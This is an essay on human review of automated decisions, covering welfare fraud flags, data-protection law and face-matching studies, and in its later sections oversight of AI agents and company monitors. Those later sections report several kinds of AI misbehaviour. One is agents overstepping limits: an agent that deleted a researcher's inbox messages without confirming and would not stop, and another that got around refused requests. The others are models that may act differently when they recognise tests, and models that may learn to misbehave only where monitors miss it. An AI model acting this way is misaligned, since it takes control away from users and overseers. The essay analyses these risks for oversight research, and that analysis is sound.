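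The hold on the trader's payment is a separate problem, because no human took part in it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, partly for temporarily deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint, explains that no human intervened in these deactivations and that drivers could not earn while their accounts were blocked. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the fine stands, an agency that automatically withholds money from people who depend on it may need a legal basis for the hold as well as for the refusal, though a one-day delay might be too minor to count.

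### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. Like organisations with flag-only systems, it said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

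In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's top court, the CJEU, held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision because banks drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have to explain how it did so, and the bank would not have the information to explain it.

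Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a score is not obviously a decision. The judges relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. They did not say how strong a score's influence must be for it to count as a decision when that influence falls short of "almost all cases".

At the invented agency, Anna upholds 21% of flags and Ben 64%, so neither resembles the banks, but the reviewer who confirms flags in batches does. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a reviewer resembles the banks, because careful reviewers would also uphold nearly all flags if nearly all were right. A better test would hide the flag from reviewers in some cases and check whether they still refuse the same claims. DWP's practice of concealing its model's referrals would help an agency on this point, since a reviewer can hardly draw on a score she never sees.

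The agency could also argue that because it runs its own model, anyone it refuses knows whom to ask for an explanation, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. This argument would be weaker if the agency bought its scores from a supplier that kept the method secret.

The EDPS suggests that organisations presume a system is making the decisions when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as cautious, practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

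Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, including when a decision is needed for a contract, even if a human could have made it. EU data protection regulators want to keep the existing ban, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The campaign network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the rewrite.

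### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

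The Act also rules out the agency's defence of the batch reviewer. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, set out what it expects of the human in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table applies the guidance's criteria to the trader.

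| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | What that could mean for the trader's claim |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | He looks at her file before the agency refuses her |
| Is able to influence the outcome | The agency pays her if he clears her |
| Has the discretion and authority to change the decision | He can clear her without fear of missing a target |
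| Understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | He knows that about six in seven flags are false |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | He opens the invoices |

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. If they read only one file in ten, the other nine decisions are still automated. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved, which would help an auditor spot a token review.

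In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the manager can see at once from the arrival times whether the flag is right, while a fraud score gives a reviewer much less to check. The ICO also warns that profiling can be hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

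Two of the ICO's other examples could cause problems for welfare agencies. It says an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, and the hold on the trader's payment looks similar. It also lists both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effects. DWP says its advances model makes no automated decisions, but on that reading the payments it lets through could count as such, even if the people who receive them are unlikely to complain.

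The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO must also produce a code of practice on AI that courts must take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective oversight.

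Under the British rules, the trader has specific rights to be told about the decision, respond to it and contest it only if the reviewer did not really assess her claim, as when he confirmed her flag in a batch. The agency is unlikely to volunteer that his review was a sham, and it holds the records that could prove it. She can use the ordinary benefits appeal either way.

### A duty to ask whether the system works

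Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that older British law can fill part of this gap. In 1976 Britain's highest court ruled against an education secretary who had ordered the council in Tameside to carry out a school reorganisation. He thought the council could not select grammar school pupils in time because teachers refused to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Since then, officials have had a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

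Huq thinks an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should also have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, even when a person is meaningfully involved. Under this rule, an agency that refused the trader largely because of her flag, without finding out that only 14% of the system's flags are right, might have acted unlawfully.

Courts, however, intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more the rationality of its decision depends on that system's reliability. Huq's argument is plausible, but it is still a proposal for how judges should apply the duty.

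### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies its rules for high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, so the agency could not avoid them by hiring a careful reviewer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile individuals, as a fraud model does. The Act would therefore probably apply to the trader's claim. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that people affected by such systems can also have a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses them.

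Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The deployer, here the agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

None of this binds the agency yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules.

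Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, and those are the areas where a wrong match can do most harm. The second check would also add less protection if both people compared only the same two photographs, because the same lookalikes could fool them both.

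### Can a law reduce automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt the article will do much to counter that bias.

One objection is that the law puts the duty on the provider alone, when the deployer should at least share it. The provider controls the screen, but the deployer controls the caseload, targets and training, which also affect whether people check the flags. Even if the provider put a warning about automation bias on every page, the deployer could still give a reviewer 200 files a day.

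The other objection is that a breach would be hard to prove. To show that the reviewer relied too much on the flag, a regulator would have to know what the reviewer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. This objection is stronger for a single case than for a whole system. A regulator may never know whether one trader was honest, but it could require the agency to plant test files with known answers and compare reviewers who see the flag with reviewers who don't.

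Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. As a more modest step, they propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on the bias. That would help, because the flight simulator experiments showed that awareness is only a partial remedy.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

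Ben Green makes a broader attack on laws of this kind. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably do what this oversight requires, which is to catch errors and bias and to adapt decisions to individual circumstances.
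3. So the condition does not remove the risks that led governments to impose it.
4. A condition that only looks like a safeguard makes faulty systems easier to adopt and shifts the blame to front-line staff.
5. So before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to prove that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it.

The first premise fits the GDPR well, though the survey's sample is not representative. Ten of the 41 documents concern risk scores in American criminal justice and Allegheny County's child protection tool, which Green included because they were controversial.

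For the second premise, Green cites much of the research on automation bias and evidence from the field. Police in London who were supposed to check live face recognition alerts judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges often override risk scores, but mostly in ways that make decisions worse.

### What newer evidence adds

An experiment by the European Commission's research body, the Joint Research Centre, supports the second premise. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although participants'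 own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Discrimination is often invisible in a single case, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. If an AI rejects 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, the difference shows only when someone compares the rejection rates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against asking case reviewers to prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence that they cannot spot an ordinary mistake, such as a misread invoice.

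Practice may make reviewers worse at that too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on tools that give people direct answers. People relied on the tools more over time and, when the tools later went wrong, were less able to notice even obvious errors.

Other findings count against the second premise. Allegheny's call screeners resisted many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and in the Colorado child welfare trial children came to less harm when teams could see a score. These results show that people can work well with a flawed or partial tool. But they do not justify the laws Green criticises, because requiring human involvement does not give people the independent information that workers in Allegheny and Colorado had.

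The fourth premise has less evidence behind it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than a warning to the judge. He also points to Detroit, where the police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on sloppy investigators, although he himself said the face recognition software was wrong 96% of the time.

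Officials in these cases used human oversight as an excuse, but the cases do not show how often agencies adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected. Amsterdam had three employees handle each flagged case and still abandoned its model when the pilot went badly.

### Designing and testing oversight

The most practical reply to Green is that agencies can design and test oversight like any other part of a system. Spatola wants agencies to check whether reviewers still detect failures after long exposure to a tool, and to keep monitoring the reviewers after the tool launches. Green accepts that better design may help, for example by having reviewers decide before they see a recommendation. He disagrees with much current law mainly about timing. Before an agency may use a tool, he wants experiments with lay people, then experiments with practitioners, and then public approval.

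A drawback of his order is that a short experiment cannot detect a reliance that takes months to develop, so some of the proof can only come from real use. An agency could instead get temporary permission for a trial in which only some reviewers see the flags, as in Colorado, and lose that permission if the results are poor.

Green would also usually have agencies leave decisions to people alone until there is evidence for the algorithm, without requiring evidence that people alone decide well. That burden of proof is lopsided, because people can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. A fairer rule would compare the proposed system with whatever the agency does now.

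Green also objects that if a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police face recognition, better oversight only makes the system easier to defend. Testing reviewers couldn't resolve this objection. It is a reason to ban particular uses, as he proposes, but it doesn't show that oversight fails where the use is legitimate, as checking benefit claims for fraud can be.

### Dignity and appeal

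Human review also serves purposes that error counts don't measure. The trader may want someone to hear why her income is irregular, and a person can recognise a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Green agrees that doing justice to individuals takes human judgement. But he objects that a right to human intervention after the decision leaves the challenge to people who have already lost their money, many of whom don't know the right exists or can't afford to pursue it.

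This is a good argument for hearing people earlier, but not for removing the reviewer. It also limits what the appeal to dignity can justify. A reviewer who confirms the flag on the trader's claim without contacting her has not heard her, even if he reads the whole file and decides correctly. To hear her, the hypothetical agency would have to phone her before refusing the claim, but a reviewer with 200 files to close that day has no time to call.

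## Human review of more capable AI systems

Anna, the careful reviewer at the invented welfare agency, protects many people because the agency's model is so often wrong. She clears 4,455 of its 4,950 false flags, but she also clears 80 fraudsters. Suppose the agency buys a much better model that flags the same 800 fraudulent claims but only eight honest ones. If Anna worked exactly as before, she would protect about seven honest people and still clear 80 fraudsters.

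She could adapt by clearing a claim only when the evidence of honesty is very strong, but she would then confirm nearly every flag.

Her position illustrates an argument that reviewing cases one by one protects people less as systems improve:

1. As a system improves, its errors become rarer.
2. The errors that remain tend to look right to people too.
3. The number of cases outgrows the number of people who can review them.
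4. People who leave a task to a system gradually lose the skill they need to check it.
5. So the better the system, the smaller the share of its errors that reviewers catch.

Even if the conclusion is right, people can be safer when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, provided the model makes far fewer of them. The agency would wrongly penalise eight people using the new model without Anna, compared with 495 using the old model with her help.

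### Do errors become rarer?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so Anna would probably catch less than 90% of the new model's false flags. But the first premise holds only if the system keeps doing the same job, and people tend to give better systems harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's research on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The article cites more ambitious tasks as one likely reason the agent works longer without supervision.

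A system that makes mistakes on one in 100 easy tasks may make them on ten in 100 hard ones. A reviewer would then have plenty of errors to find, though she might not be able to recognise them.

### A face-matching experiment

Face recognition offers a direct test of whether the remaining errors look right to people. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They then collected false matches, pairs of different people that the software rates similar enough to be the same person.

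The false-match rate is the share of all pairs of different people that the software wrongly matches, and a stricter threshold lowers it. The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, but not a threshold that allows one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the strictest from one in 100,000 to one in a million. From each band, the researchers picked three of the pairs that each algorithm rated as most alike.

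The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs of photographs from one algorithm in random order. Nine pairs were false matches, and three were true matches showing the same person on different days. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

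| Pairs | Accepted as the same person | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, loosest band | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| False matches, middle band | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| False matches, strictest band | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| True matches | 67% | | |

The middle percentage follows from the published d′ and c. Reviewers accepted false matches more than twice as often in the strictest band as in the loosest, which supports the second premise. According to the paper's discussion, the reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half, but the paper's figures show a fall from about 91% to 79%.

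Reviewers' c was lower in the strictest band because the faces there looked more alike, so reviewers accepted more false matches. Because the calculation uses the same true matches for every band, accepting more false matches automatically lowers both d′ and c. Reviewers could hardly have become readier to say "same" in that band, since the bands came in random order and nobody told them which pair belonged to which.

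Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. The researchers had chosen true matches with low similarity scores, and the many false matches in the test may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

The results also differed by algorithm. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted about one in six of the false matches from two of the algorithms and almost three in ten from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them. The advice is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that band. Some pairs were false matches from two algorithms, so the 21% figure is based on nine pairs of faces. With 801 reviewers, the result is precise for those nine pairs, but another nine could give a different result.

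### Fewer errors, though harder to catch

Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people, and reviewers check every match.

| False-match rate | False matches | Removed by reviewers | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 915 | 85 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The stricter setting leaves about two errors instead of 85, although reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Even with no reviewers, it would leave only ten. Loosening the threshold so that reviewers catch a larger share would be a serious mistake.

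These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers picked the hardest pairs in each band, so reviewers might reject more of the ordinary false matches. But the researchers didn't show reviewers the algorithm's result. A police officer who checks a match knows the software has reported one, and automation bias could make the officer accept more errors. Security camera photographs are also usually worse than passport photographs.

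The calculation also assumes a fixed number of comparisons. If better software led the police to compare 100 times as many pairs, the stricter setting would produce 1,000 false matches, and about 210 would survive review. That is more than twice as many as survived under the looser setting with the original number of comparisons.

Review also loses true matches at the stricter setting. If the same reviewers saw 100 true matches, they would reject about 33 of them while removing eight false ones. That may be worthwhile when a match could lead to an arrest, but probably not when it only unlocks an office door.

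### More cases than people can read

AI agents can quickly increase the number of cases for people to review. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, observe the result and act again, so one request can produce hundreds of actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that systems of several agents can overwhelm oversight before people have time to intervene.

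OpenAI uses software to check what coding agents do inside the company. The software examined tens of millions of sessions in its first five months, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026). At ten minutes per session, reading 20 million of them would take about 2,000 people a full year.

The software marked about 1,000 conversations as moderately serious and in need of human review, and none as most serious. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests. A small team can read that many carefully. So even as the number of conversations grows too large for people to read them all, they can still review a well-chosen few, but they depend on the software to choose them.

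### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the fourth premise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, then leaves them to handle the failures, which demand the most skill.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

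The clinics did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so different patients or busier doctors could explain part of the fall. A few months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may still have been able to find adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's prompts.

Organisations can work against skill loss by having people do part of the job unaided, as pilots do when they practise manual flying in simulators. The harder problem may be staff who never learned the job without the system. Allegheny's first call screeners had learned it that way, but these staff would need planned practice without the system.

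### Agents that ask for permission

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Such a request works much like a flag.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users see far fewer plans than requests.

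An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

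*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing requests does not always work. One participant refused several, but the agent continued another way, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

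Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). The classifier's remaining errors therefore looked right to people too, as the second premise predicts. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had none of their own files to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But a catch rate of 14% is so low that real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

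People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving individual steps, but an approval rate doesn't count the interruptions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

### Monitors inside AI companies

AI companies also use monitors, which are programs that check what agents do and flag suspicious behaviour for staff. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

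A monitor may work while the agent is acting or afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action. Such monitoring only flags actions, so it can help staff fix a problem or prevent the next one, but it can't stop a file from leaving the company once the agent has sent it.

OpenAI calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a practical safeguard, but says it works only as long as the reasoning stays informative and readable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of each of the company's methods, including monitoring. Anthropic says one weakness of its risk assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

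METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

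Jurkovic and colleagues based this relatively brief review only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, unless the safeguards also improve.

A monitor can also fail because it isn't applied to the right activity. METR reported the same month that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, when two researchers began testing it in the summer. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

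It is hard to know how much a monitor misses. One piece of evidence for OpenAI's monitor is that it flagged everything employees had reported themselves. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which describes the system, a reader called this a low bar, because employees' reports are weak evidence about how well it catches behaviour designed to escape notice. Someone replied that a model would first have to plan such behaviour, and that its written reasoning would probably reveal the plan. That is a fair answer for models that reason in readable text, but it doesn't make employees' reports a better test, since the monitor could flag everything employees report even if both notice only clumsy misbehaviour.

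### What carries over from welfare and policing

When AI agents rarely cause serious harm, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false flags. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in 20 of 20 million sessions. A monitor that flags 90% of those and one in 10,000 of the others would give staff 18 true flags and about 2,000 false ones. Staff would open about 110 harmless sessions for every harmful one, and could become as inattentive as doctors who get too many drug warnings.

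A false flag on an AI agent does much less harm than one on a welfare claimant. An agent loses no income while somebody investigates it, so an AI company can accept many more false flags than a welfare agency should. Reviewers also have better evidence. They can read a full log of the agent's commands and, unlike welfare officers, can often run the same task again with one detail changed.

The comparison with welfare is weakest for testing. A fraud model gives a file the same score whether it comes from a claimant or an auditor, but a capable AI system may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. Its behavior on planted cases may then not reflect its behavior in ordinary use.

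People who commit benefit fraud also behave differently when they expect a check. But one cautious fraudster affects one claim, while a company may run millions of sessions with the same model. A fault that tests miss could appear in every session where the conditions that trigger it occur.

An AI company can use a monitor's flags to train the model it watches. The model may then learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only in ways the monitor doesn't flag. The number of flags falls in both cases. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on its models' written reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

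### AI help for reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

An AI reviewer can still share the blind spots of the system it checks, particularly if both learned from similar data. One way to measure this is to count how many of the first system's known errors the second catches, as with the six commands that testers refused but the classifier missed. Outsiders can also find blind spots. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

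Software could instead help people judge cases for themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that tools should show users the agent's important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources it used. It is safer to base this summary on a log of what happened than on the agent's own account, which may leave out a deleted file. It also helps if the reviewer can quickly confirm each item. According to Reid and colleagues, agents do well in software development partly because programs can test the results, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer.

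When a classifier decides which commands to allow, people no longer review those commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study. A person who checks one important change a day is in a better position to judge it well than one who answers 100 requests in an afternoon.

### Checking samples instead of every case

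Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. Systemic oversight needs far fewer reviewers and can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as unequal error rates between groups.

Random samples work well for finding common faults. If staff carefully read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found nothing seriously wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 had a serious problem that a careful reader would notice. The sessions are also real work rather than staged tests, so the agent has less reason to behave differently in them.

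Samples are nearly useless for detecting very rare disasters. If one session in a million ended in disaster, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 20,000 serious problems among 20 million sessions.

### Limits set before deployment

An organisation can decide in advance what the system may do when an action could cause a disaster. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and passes the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it could do.

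An instruction to the agent is not a limit of this kind, because the agent may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and it did not stop when she told it to.

Yan also tested whether ordinary people would set useful limits for themselves. 113 American adults with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on the actions that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven of the overreaching ones. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for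 each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 60% | 40% |
| Decided what the model passed on | 54% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because 81% of their rules were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved more than the other groups. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups said they felt well in control.

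The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the comparison is not fully random. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would welcome. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

In the experiment, Yan decided beforehand which rule applied to each action. In real use, software would have to recognise that a tool spends money or deletes files. Yan tested a language model on this task using the tools' descriptions, and a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

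A sandbox closes the agent off from other files and networks, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff start using them.

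An agent without access to a customer database can't delete it, even if a tired user approves every request. But an agent that maintains the database needs that access, so somebody still has to decide which deletions to allow.
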